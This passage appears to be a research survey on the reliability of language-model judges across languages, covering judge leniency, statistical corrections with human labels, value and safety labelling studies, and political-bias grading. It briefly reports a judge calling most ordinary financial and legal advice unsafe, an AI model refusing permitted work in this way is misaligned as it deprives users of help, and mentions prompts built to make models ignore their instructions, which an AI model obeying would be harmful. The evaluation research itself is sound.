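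The direct scores suggest that GPT-4 is lenient in general. On average across the ten languages, it scored its own replies 2.1 points higher than people did, GPT-3.5 Turbo's 2.4 points higher, and those of Llama-3 8B, an unrelated model, 1.9 points higher.

### A language gap that the judge missed

This leniency hid large differences between languages. The table compares average direct scores in Odia and Telugu. Navarasa is a version of Gemma trained further on Indian languages.

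| Author of the replies | People: Odia | People: Telugu | GPT-4: Odia | GPT-4: Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.50 | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.00 | 2.65 | 4.60 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.05 | 4.20 | 4.95 | 5.00 |
| Navarasa | 2.40 | 4.15 | 3.20 | 4.55 |

People scored GPT-4's Telugu replies almost three points above its Odia replies, but GPT-4, as judge, gave both sets the same average. People also scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies higher in Telugu, while GPT-4 scored them higher in Odia. Someone with only GPT-4's scores would not have seen that people rated both models lower in Odia.

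So a judge from the same family did hide a difference between languages, but the shared family was probably not the main reason, because the difference also disappeared for Llama-3 8B. It remained for Navarasa, whose replies GPT-4 criticised more readily.

The human scores are imperfect too. Each average covers only 20 replies, and the two languages had different questions and different annotators. Annotators could also mark a reply as gibberish, which set its score to zero. All 20 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's Odia replies scored zero, yet in the pairwise task people ranked it above four other models in Odia. The Odia annotators may have been unusually strict in the direct task, in which case the true gap is smaller than three points. But GPT-4 gave its own replies between 4.85 and 5 in all ten languages, so its scores could hardly have reflected a gap of any size.

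### Judges from five developers

Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft Research returned to these data with five judges: GPT-4, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 1,182 replies in eight languages and calculated the average correlation between individual raters.

| Criterion | Between people | Between model judges | Between judges and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
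| No invented content | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On natural language, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. Independent random errors can't explain this, because if people and models were measuring the same quality, the agreement between them (the last figure in that row) would also be about 0.36. The judges must have shared some standard for natural language that people did not.

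The five judges come from five developers, which is further evidence that a judge from outside the family can repeat an error. Averaging several judges didn't solve the problem, because the average moved towards what the models had in common. The judges did much better on task quality, where a reply either meets the request or doesn't. Warmth depends heavily on wording, so it may be closer to the criterion on which the judges did worst.

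### Stable rankings in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

Because the questions in *PARIKSHA* differed between languages, they may account for some of the differences in scores. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026) held the task constant. Six models wrote customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same templates, which specified details such as the industry and the customer's problem. GPT-5 mini then scored 100 conversations per model in each language.

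For grammar, readability and fluency, the published averages put the six models in the same order in every language, apart from one tie. The rankings changed between languages for "label recovery", which measures how often the judge can work out from a conversation which template settings produced it. For Claude Sonnet 4, the judge's accuracy was 36% in Finnish and 75% in Hungarian.

Chung and Freienthal emphasise a different result, that coherence rankings were inconsistent across languages. They report a tau of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. But their published averages give a tau of about 0.8 for both pairs, and their appendix describes the Finnish–Hungarian ranking as stable, so the coherence result is doubtful.

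Stable rankings don't rule out a language bias. Every model received a lower grammar score in Estonian than in Hungarian, with averages of 2.2 and 2.7. The judge may have been harsher on Estonian, or the models may have written worse Estonian than Hungarian, since identical templates don't guarantee equally good conversations. Human labels in both languages could separate these explanations, but Chung and Freienthal had labels for only 100 conversations, all in Estonian.

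### How often researchers check their judges

The 2026 survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, by A. Seza Doğruöz and colleagues, examined how researchers validate model judges outside English. Of 650 papers that mention model judges, it counted 33 as multilingual or lower-resource. That count is probably too low, because the search terms for titles and abstracts included words such as "multilingual" but not the names of languages.

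Fifteen of the 33 papers used judges from a single model family, and ten of those used only GPT models. Twenty-three papers compared the judge with people or reference labels in at least one language. Eight did not check the judge directly, and the other two tested only its consistency.

A bigger problem is that researchers often did not check judges in all the languages where they used them. According to a survey by Doğruöz and colleagues, Mendonca and colleagues built a judge of dialogue for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Thakur and colleagues used a judge in 18 languages, including Telugu and Yoruba, and treated its preferences as correct. The survey recommends checking the judge in every language where researchers use it, with people labelling at least a small sample.

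### Correcting a measured rate with human labels

A human-labelled sample can do more than reveal a bad judge. Researchers can use it to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each language, then solve the measurement formula for the true rate:

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. In the invented example of caution in Hindi, the judge reported 56%, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.7. The corrected rate is

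(0.56 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.26 / 0.65 = 40%

In English, where the judge's figure was 42% and both error rates were 10%, the correction gives 0.32 / 0.8 = 40%, which removes the false 14-point gap.

The correction requires knowing, for each language, how often the judge misses unsafe replies and how often it flags safe ones. Neither rate can be worked out from a single agreement figure. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety labels with human labels on 3,000 replies in English and South Asian languages, and found an average kappa of 0.63 across languages. A judge that mostly misses unsafe replies and one that mostly flags safe ones could both have that kappa, but their results would need opposite corrections.

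#### The uncertainty with 200 labels

In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues derive a formula for it. If the judge has labelled so many replies that sampling error in the measured rate is negligible, the formula becomes

variance = [(1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

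Here p is the true rate, m₀ is the number of human-labelled replies without the property, and m₁ is the number with it. Of 200 random Hindi replies, about 120 would lack caution and 80 would have it. The variance is then about 0.0017, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √0.0017, or 8 percentage points. The corrected Hindi rate is 40% ± 8 percentage points.

With another 200 labels in English, the corrected difference between the languages is 0 ± 10 points. This margin is narrow enough to reject the false 14-point gap, but too wide to detect a real difference of 5 points. Halving it would take four times as many labels.

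The 200 human labels would give a slightly more precise estimate without the judge. If people find caution in 40% of a random sample of 200, the margin of error is 7 points. The correction is less precise because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's errors, not to estimate the rate directly. Lee and colleagues calculate that, at a true rate of 50%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 85% on both to be worth including. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer.

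A method called PPI++, which Fiedler also tested, uses both kinds of evidence:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all replies − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones, and in the Hindi example the best value is about 0.63. Suppose people find caution in 36% of the sample, while the judge finds it in 53% of the sample and 56% of all replies. The difference between the judge's two rates suggests that the sample happened to contain too few cautious replies. The estimate is therefore 36 + 0.63 × (56 − 53) = 37.9%. With 200 labels, the margin falls to about 5 points.

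All these margins treat the human labels as correct, though people can disagree about values.

#### Why a correction estimated in English fails elsewhere

It would be cheaper to label replies in English and use the same correction everywhere. Applied to the Hindi result, the English error rates give

(0.56 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 57.5%

This is further from the true 40% than the uncorrected 56%. A correction that uses the same error rates in both languages can enlarge the gap between them but cannot remove a false one. Here it widens the false gap between Hindi and English from 14 points to 17.5, because it divides the measured gap by 0.8.

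Lee and colleagues' method allows the true rate to differ between the labelled sample and the main study, but it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A language bias breaks that assumption. Fiedler shows that the resulting error is largest when the judge is weak. For Mistral Large's verdicts on Gemma's biology answers, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.09. The method divides by this number, which makes any mistake in the error rates about 11 times as large.

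*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports an error that an English sample could have missed. Gemma 4 31B labelled whether models had refused a request, and a native speaker reviewed 320 of its labels in each of five Indian languages. The reviewers agreed with 95.6% of the labels in Hindi, 93.4% in Bengali and 92.8% in Tamil, but only 79% in Telugu. In all 68 Telugu disagreements, Gemma had marked a refusal where the reviewer saw compliance. A second judge, GPT-6 Luna, agreed with Gemma as well in the Indian languages as in other languages, so comparing the two judges did not reveal the problem.

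The Telugu reviewer may have defined refusal differently from the others, and a second Telugu reviewer could have tested that. The reviewers also saw the judge's label before giving their own, which probably raised agreement in every language. The 320 replies answered only 16 prompts, and four of those prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. Repeated errors on one prompt are less informative than errors on different prompts, so a sample of 200 labels should come from 200 different conversations.

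Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, propose a correction that needs several judges but no human labels. From each score, it subtracts the part that is peculiar to one judge in one language:

part to subtract = score − judge's average − language's average + overall average

On a set of replies in seven languages, this raised the judges' agreement with human preferences from 68.7% to 76.6%. But the method can't remove an error that all the judges share. Suppose judge A reports caution in 42% of English replies and 56% of Hindi ones, while judge B reports 40% and 46%. Judge A's average is 49%, the Hindi average is 51% and the overall average is 46%, so the method subtracts 56 − 49 − 51 + 46 = 2 points from judge A's Hindi rate. After all four adjustments, both judges report a gap of 10 points, the average of their original gaps of 14 and 6. If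 the replies are equally cautious in both languages, the judges now agree on a gap that doesn't exist. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that removing a shared error requires an outside reference, such as human labels.

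## Labelling values and harms in several languages

Human labels can expose an error that all judging models share, but only if people agree on the right label. In the Indian-language study, people agreed moderately well on answer quality. The harmfulness of a reply and the values it expresses are more open to interpretation, and both human and model verdicts on them vary with language.

### Judging whether an answer's values are appropriate

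X-Value, a test set from February 2026, measures whether judges can tell if the values in an answer are appropriate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*. It contains 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages, on subjects such as migration, religion, national history and bioethics. The questions came from websites such as Reddit and Zhihu. Some answers came from the same sites, some from ordinary chatbots and some from models without the usual safety restrictions.

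An opinion that is acceptable in one country may be offensive in another, so the annotators first sorted the questions into matters of consensus, which law, science or ethical convention largely settles, and matters of pluralism, on which people differ and no single standard applies. They also recorded whether each issue was global or regional, because a question can be settled within one country and open elsewhere.

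If a question was classed as a matter of consensus, an answer had to keep to the accepted position, avoid excusing wrongdoing and not mislead by selecting facts. If it was classed as a matter of pluralism, the answer had to respect local law and custom, cover the main viewpoints and not push one of them. A one-sided answer could therefore pass on a question of consensus but fail on one of pluralism. The annotators then checked each sentence for false facts, inflammatory examples, insults and dangerous advice. Failing any check made the whole answer inappropriate.

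Ten leading models judged the answers twice, once with only a short definition and once with a rubric based on the annotators' checks. The table shows six of them, with the definition result first and the rubric result second.

| Judge | Appropriate answers accepted | Inappropriate answers caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92% → 37% | 58% → 95% | 70% → 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% → 55% | 68% → 93% | 76% → 80% |
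| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% → 78% | 57% → 85% | 70% → 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 58% | 69% → 95% | 76% → 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% → 78% | 60% → 83% | 71% → 81% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 97% → 88% | 55% → 78% | 70% → 81% |

These figures imply that about 65% of the answers were inappropriate, so a judge that rejected everything would be right about 65% of the time. The accuracy of 69% to 76% with only a definition is poor by that standard.

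The rubric raised the overall accuracy of all ten judges, but largely by making them stricter. GPT-5.2 labelled about 40% of the answers inappropriate with the definition and about 84% with the rubric. Its slope in the measurement formula (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) fell from 0.50 to 0.32. If its error rates were the same in two languages, a real 20-point difference between them would appear as 10 points with the definition and 6 with the rubric. The slope also fell for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but rose for the other seven judges.

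The judges are strict partly because one failed check is enough to reject an answer. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm on each of seven checks, it will reject about 30% of appropriate answers. Some checks were also very hard for the judges, whose F1 scores on inflammatory or sensitive examples were only 23% to 32%.

#### Accuracy by language

The next table shows overall accuracy with the rubric in seven of the languages.

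| Language | Average of ten judges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen 3.5 Plus | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 85% | 89% | 84% | 87% | 79% |
| Thai | 85% | 86% | 85% | 91% | 79% |
| French | 84% | 87% | 85% | 86% | 75% |
| Chinese | 82% | 79% | 82% | 82% | 79% |
| English | 78% | 83% | 84% | 73% | 72% |
| Urdu | 76% | 84% | 75% | 83% | 64% |
| Vietnamese | 75% | 74% | 76% | 78% | 72% |

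These models probably don't read Thai better than English. The questions, answers and annotators differed between languages, so the English set may have been harder, or its annotators may have applied a different standard. Each language also has only 250 to 350 answers, so a single judge's accuracy has a margin of error of 4 or 5 points.

The two Claude models judged the same Urdu answers, so the difference between them is more informative. With the rubric, Opus 4.5 was right 84% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 75%. With the definition alone, they were about equal, at 78% and 80%. Successive models from one developer can evidently apply the same instructions differently, so models in the same family don't necessarily make the same errors.

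#### How models influenced the human labels

X-Value's human labels are not independent of model judgments. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the answers before people did. Each group of 50 answers was meant to include 10 that all three models accepted, 10 that all three rejected and 30 on which they split. To pass quality control, annotators had to reject more than 95% of the answers that all three models had rejected.

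Five models reviewed the answers that human annotators had accepted. If at least four models flagged an answer, the annotators reconsidered it with the models' comments to hand. The models did not review rejected answers. This process could make the labels stricter and closer to the models' judgments.

Two native speakers labelled each answer, and a third resolved their disagreements. If the two labels could not be reconciled, the researchers replaced the answer with another. Replacing these answers gives each remaining answer a clear label, but it removes the cases where native speakers most strongly disagree.

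### One reply, several safety verdicts

X-Value can't isolate the effect of language because its texts differ between languages. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, from May 2026, used the same content in every language. GPT-4o mini answered 300 requests for advice or decisions on matters such as finance, hiring and visas, and 56 requests involving violence, crime or self-harm. Google Translate translated the requests and replies into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. GPT-4o mini also rewrote each advice reply in ten ways, such as more formally, more cautiously or with the conclusion last.

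Six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about every version, including whether the reply was safe. The table shows how often a judge gave different safety verdicts on two versions of the same reply.

| Judge | Advice, translated | Advice, paraphrased | Violence, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 15% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 22% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 2% | 3% |
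| Command A | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 1% | 15% |

Gemini changed its verdict more often when the English wording changed than when the language did. Translation always changes the wording too, so researchers should check how often a paraphrase alone changes the verdict before they attribute a change to language. Some of the paraphrases made a recommendation stronger or weaker, though, which could justify a different safety verdict.

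Those judges called nearly every advice reply safe, so their low figures for advice don't mean that they were reliable. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09 for Command A's verdicts across languages. GPT-4o mini, which had written the replies, gave all of them the same safety verdict in all six languages. Llama, Gemma and Command A behaved almost identically, so self-preference probably doesn't explain this result.

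Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a model should not give such advice in regulated fields. This helps to explain why alpha among the six judges was slightly below zero in every language, although two judges' verdicts matched 74% to 79% of the time. (The published figures for French and Farsi advice are identical on all six questions, which is probably a copying error.)

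The judges agreed much more on the safety of replies to violent requests. Alpha was 0.60 in English and 0.61 in French, but 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. GPT-4o mini had mostly refused these requests in standard phrases, and a judge can recognise a refusal from its wording.

Advice is harder to judge because the fault is often an omission. A reply that only predicts a credit score of 700 to 750 contains nothing alarming, so a judge has to notice that it lacks a disclaimer. The researchers read Gemini's verdicts in English and Hindi and found that it was better at detecting appropriate content than at spotting omissions. In one case, it called the Hindi translation unsafe because it had no warning, but called the English original safe even though the warning was missing there too.

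The judges also disagree about what "safe" means when a model gives financial or legal advice, and understanding Hindi better wouldn't resolve that. The study had no human labels, so it can't show whether Haiku was too strict or the others too lenient.

### People and a judge in ten languages

Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a test that included human labels, with counterparts from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which ran up to February 2025. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B answered prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, as well as prompts designed to trick them into ignoring their instructions. The organisers chose a judge from a third model family so that it would not favour a model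 from its own family.

The judge's verdicts still differed from people's by very different amounts:

| Language of the prompts | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Kiswahili | 5% or less |

The Japanese team published the details for 400 replies from each tested model, which show the direction of the errors.

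| Tested model | Unacceptable replies: people, judge | Refusals: people, judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81, 41 | 152, 67 |
| Model 2 | 30, 11 | 224, 150 |

The judge never labelled a reply unacceptable when people accepted it, but it missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable replies and almost two thirds of Model 2's. In its labels, a 12.75-point difference between the models shrank to 7.5 points. If the judge caught nearly all the unacceptable replies in another language, Japanese replies would look safer by comparison than they were.

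Across languages, the judge's most common mistake was to accept a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. It also had trouble with polite refusals. The annotators found that models tend to refuse indirectly in Farsi, Japanese, Korean and French, where a blunt refusal can seem rude. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the reply. In Kiswahili, it reported many more refusals than people did. A study that relied on this judge could find a false difference in caution between Kiswahili and Farsi.

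The headline figures seem to mix these two kinds of error. In French, people and the judge disagreed 3% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable, but 8% of the time about refusals on two of the three data sets. The overall French figure of 8.3% is much closer to the refusal figure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry group, mentions the gaps in Japanese and Telugu alongside evidence that safety training weakens outside English. But some of the disagreement in Japanese concerned harmless replies that the judge failed to recognise as refusals.

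The models did not always reply in the language of the prompt. In one part of the Japanese test, 62% of the replies were in English. One model answered half of its Cantonese prompts in English and another 42% in Mandarin. Some of the errors listed under Japanese may therefore involve replies written in English.

#### Differences between the annotators

The human verdicts also varied. Most languages had few annotators, and Korea's four reviewers often disagreed. Some changed their minds on a second reading, sometimes after looking at the judge's output. A French annotator and an English one reached opposite verdicts on similar replies about disabling copyright protection, because they disagreed about how much detail makes a reply usable as instructions.

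The Cantonese annotator judged replies by the law in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright, so a prompt meant to test copyright violations with that poem was harmless. An annotator in a country with longer copyright terms could have understood the prompt equally well and judged it harmful.

The Japanese team noted that annotators could see the judge's verdict and recommended hiding it in future. The next joint exercise, on AI agents, used two judges instead of one, but annotators could again consult the judges' verdicts (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). When calculating how often judges and people disagreed, the researchers also left out tasks that people considered impossible to assess. Both choices probably made the judges look more accurate.

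### Which values does a text express?

Anthropic's value labels are closer to judging whether a text *expresses* a value than whether its values are appropriate. In *Measuring Value Expressions in Social Media Posts*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to rate 5,211 English posts from X. Each person rated 30 posts, scoring from 0 to 6 how strongly each post expressed each of 19 values. The values came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values and included caring, humility, tradition and achievement.

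The raters completed training and passed a short test, but they still agreed very little. On a typical post, the correlation between two people's ratings of the 19 values was 0.201. GPT-4o, without extra training, had an even lower correlation with individual raters, at 0.165. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Raters agreed that it expressed concern for others and not tradition, but they were divided on humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble about judging people by appearance.

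The correlation exaggerates the disagreement. Many posts express few values, and if two people each mark one value but choose different ones, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree on the other 17. If neither marks any values, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined and the post is left out.

Human disagreement doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's result. If each person's ratings were a shared reading plus independent noise, a model that captured the shared reading perfectly would have a correlation of √0.201 = 0.45 with one rater. After training on the average ratings of 600 posts with high agreement, GPT-4o reached 0.294, higher than the 0.201 between people. This is possible because a model can learn to predict the average, while a single rater's scores also reflect personal opinions.

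Some of those opinions were systematic. For 8 of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. Republicans saw some values, such as humility and stimulation, more often than other raters did. When Epstein and colleagues included each person's answers to 25 calibration questions, the correlation rose to 0.334.

If Hindi readers care more about a value, on average, than English readers do, they may see more of it in the same content. A judge that gives that content the same label in both languages would then seem to have missed a real difference.

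#### Experts with shared rules

Experts agreed more when they followed detailed rules. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection of news articles and party manifestos that Yeste and Rosso used. It has 74,231 sentences in nine languages. The 66 annotators had research experience with values. They trained on example sentences and all labelled the same practice speech, then marked passages that expressed any of the same 19 values. When several values seemed possible, they were to favour the one the text expressed most directly. Language team leaders met weekly to settle difficult cases.

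Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.49 overall, ranging from 0.34 in German and 0.37 in English to 0.66 in French and 0.68 in Greek. These figures are not directly comparable with the correlation of 0.201, because the statistics and tasks differ. Expertise alone may explain little of the better agreement, since earlier research found that experts' alpha was only about 0.1 higher than other annotators'.

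Alpha in this study also leaves out disagreement about whether a value was present. The researchers calculated it only for passages that two annotators had both marked, with at least half of the words in common, so it measures only whether they chose the same value. Estimating how often a value appears in French and Hebrew requires measuring both kinds of agreement.

Expert curators then settled the disagreements, so the published data have a single set of labels. The team leaders also compared English translations of similar passages from different languages to look for systematic differences in how the teams applied the values. The annotators' own values were only weakly and unsystematically related to their labels, unlike those of the raters on X. Training may have helped the annotators set their own views aside, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

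### What human validation can mean

Researchers can use expert labels to test whether a judge applies a written definition correctly, and ordinary readers' ratings to test whether it predicts how a reply comes across. Better agreement among experts doesn't make their labels a better guide to what ordinary readers see. If Anthropic says that Claude's Hindi replies contain more of the values it defines as warm, trained annotators could check that. But evidence that Hindi speakers will find Claude warmer has to come from ordinary Hindi speakers.

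A majority vote can distort the second kind of evidence. Suppose every Hindi reply seems warm to 60% of its readers and every English reply to 40%, a real difference of 20 points. The table shows the share of replies that a majority of readers would label warm.

| Readers per reply | Hindi | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 37 points |
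| Very many | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

Adding readers makes the majority label for warmth more stable, but it also makes the gap between languages more misleading. A judge that reproduced these labels perfectly would report the same exaggerated gap. Researchers can avoid this by recording the share of readers who see warmth in each reply. One reader per reply is enough to estimate the average share if researchers assign many different readers at random, but they need several readers for the same reply to measure disagreement.

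A fair comparison between languages also needs some readers who rate responses in both, such as people who use Claude in Hindi and English. If a reader calls almost everything warm, that habit will affect their ratings in both languages and mostly cancel out when the researchers compare them. But bilingual readers and people who use Claude only in Hindi may have different expectations of politeness, so the study would need both groups.

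## Political labels checked with another judge, or with none

Whether a reply treats two political sides fairly is as open to interpretation as whether it sounds warm. Researchers measuring political bias have tried several ways to rely less on judges related to the models they grade. Anthropic had GPT-5 repeat part of the grading done by a Claude model. A study in 16 languages measured political lean without using a model as a judge. Two other projects compared answers about China in Chinese and English, one using a panel of six judges.

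### GPT-5 checks Claude's grading

In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded six models, including itself and Claude Opus 4.1. Each model answered 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in a pair took opposite sides, such as the Democratic and Republican positions on healthcare. Sonnet assessed whether the model had helped both sides equally well, with similar depth and evidence, whether it had refused, and whether its replies acknowledged opposing views.

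Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Opus 4.1 95%, Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. As the judge, Sonnet rated two competitors above both Claude models, so it showed no crude favouritism, but a bias of a few points could still explain why GPT-5 scored lower than the Claude models.

To check the grader, Anthropic had Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 grade part of the material again. The table compares their grades with Sonnet's.

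| Comparison with Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on even-handedness | 94% | 92% |
| Correlation of models' even-handedness scores | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Correlation of scores for opposing views | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Correlation of refusal scores | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Anthropic notes that a similar exercise with human graders produced only 85% agreement. But the six scores average 89.5%, so two graders would agree 81% of the time by chance if the rechecked pairs were typical. In that case, 92% agreement is a kappa of only about 0.57. Even with 92% agreement, one model's score could differ by 48 points between the graders if each model supplied a sixth of the pairs and all the disagreements involved that model.

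The two graders disagreed with Sonnet about equally often, on 6% and 8% of pairs, yet Opus reproduced Sonnet's scores for the models almost perfectly and GPT-5 did not. Opus's disagreements must have mostly cancelled out within each model, while GPT-5's moved some models' scores more than others. We would expect this pattern if the two Claude graders shared a standard, but the evidence is weak. If the correlation of 0.86 rests on six models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.98.

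The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains where GPT-5's grades on a subsample of 250 prompts differed from Claude's. The largest gap was on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it, or in which both sides got help but one got a clearer or better-supported case. Claude failed such pairs. Part of the gap may be technical. Sonnet's grades came from the probabilities it assigned to each possible grade, and GPT-5's came from the grade it wrote, so the two cut-offs can't match exactly.

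The graders disagreed most about Llama, which is unrelated to either of them, so that disagreement came from different readings of the same rubric rather than from family preference. The check also can't cleanly test for family preference, because GPT-5 was both a grader and one of the models compared. If Claude rated Claude above GPT-5, and GPT-5 rated the two equally, either grader could be the biased one. A grader from a developer with no model in the test would give clearer evidence.

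The test mainly covered US politics, and Anthropic reports results only for English. It therefore provides no evidence on whether a Claude judge evaluates Hindi and English text the same way.

### Locating a neutral text without a verdict

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, avoided verdicts altogether in their main measurement. They had 11 models from nine developers write about 14 topics in 16 languages. Each combination of model, language and topic is a "cell", which makes 2,464 cells and about 74,000 passages. The method works on one cell at a time:

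1. The model writes ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. One English prompt asks for a news article on climate change "supporting environmental policies". A neutral prompt has a word such as "regarding" in place of "supporting".
2. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar content get similar lists.
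3. A logistic regression finds the weighted sum of those numbers that best separates the ten passages for the position from the ten against it. This is the linear probe.
4. The probe gives each neutral passage a probability p of belonging with the passages for the position. The score is 2p − 1, so a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.4, and an evenly balanced passage scores 0.
5. The average over the ten neutral passages is the cell's "neutral point".

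The researchers repeated this with three embedding models, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. The prompt already determines whether a passage is for or against, so nobody has to label it.

The probe is fairly weak on single passages. Given one passage from each side, it puts them in the right order 79% of the time. Averages work better. In 94.9% of cells, the passages for the position scored higher on average than those against it.

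The next table shows the neutral points for five topics, averaged over the 11 models. A positive number means the neutral passages in that language were closer to the case for the position than they were in the average language.

| Topic | English | Hindi | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | +0.52 | +0.04 | +0.71 | −0.96 |
| Gender | +0.23 | −0.57 | +0.30 | −0.40 |
| Immigration | −0.45 | +0.08 | +0.43 | −0.18 |
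| Healthcare | −0.70 | +0.17 | −0.13 | +0.22 |
| AI regulation | +0.01 | −0.40 | −0.11 | +0.49 |

Subtracting one average per language helped with the Cambridge judges' quality scores, but it would do little here because no language leans the same way throughout.

#### Language against choice of model

Amayuelas and colleagues then divided the variation in the scores among its possible sources:

| Source | Share of all variation |
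|---|---|
| Differences between passages in one cell | 88.0% |
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% |

Only the last three rows are systematic. Language accounts for 62% of that part and the choice of model for 12%. The study's main finding is therefore that prompt language matters about five times as much as the model. The models also resemble one another. The average pattern of ten models predicted that of the eleventh with a mean correlation of 0.61.

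The factor of five is less certain than it looks, because all 11 models received the same prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the prompt phrases once into each language. If its Thai word for "opposing" was a little too strong, every model's Thai results would shift together, and the analysis would count that as an effect of language. An automatic audit flagged possible polarity problems in 29 of the 225 translated words that set the stance. Swapping one such word for a synonym had an effect of 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. A different translation would therefore have to matter much more than a synonym to explain the whole result, but it could explain some of it.

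The random choice of prompts is another problem. For each topic and language, the researchers drew ten neutral prompts at random from the topic's 125 possible ones. The ten apparently differed between languages. Only 124 of the 224 combinations of topic and language covered all five aspects of the topic, and that number would be a multiple of 16 if all 16 languages had used the same draw. So a difference between Hindi and English on immigration may partly reflect which prompts each language got.

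The published figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. Differences between prompts that affected all the models alike make up at most 45.3% of the variation within cells. Averaging over ten prompts leaves a tenth of that:

0.453 × 88.0 / 10 = 4.0% of all variation

In the analysis, this would have counted as an effect of language. Without it, language would account for 3.4% and the models for 1.4%, so the factor of five would fall to about 2.4. The prompts for the two argued sides also depended on chance, which could lower the factor further. Language probably still matters more than the model on this measure, but finding out by how much would require repeating the test with the same ten prompts in every language.

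The human check doesn't settle the question either. Three people rated neutral passages in English, Spanish, Greek or Russian. Within each language, their average ratings by topic correlated with the probe's at 0.51 to 0.77, so the probe orders topics roughly as people do. But the study is about differences between languages, and nobody checked, for example, whether the Greek passages on immigration really lean further to one side than the English ones.

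#### What the probe takes from its embedding models

An embedding model is also a trained language model, and it may represent some languages badly. The design removes one form of this bias. If the model shifts every Hindi embedding in the same direction, the passages for, against and in between all move together, so the neutral point stays in the same place relative to the others. If a judge adds half a point to every Hindi reply, nothing similar cancels the error.

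An error that affects neutral passages differently from argued ones would remain. For example, if an embedding model represents courtesy and approval in much the same way in Hindi, balanced but courteous Hindi reports would be embedded close to the approving passages and look biased.

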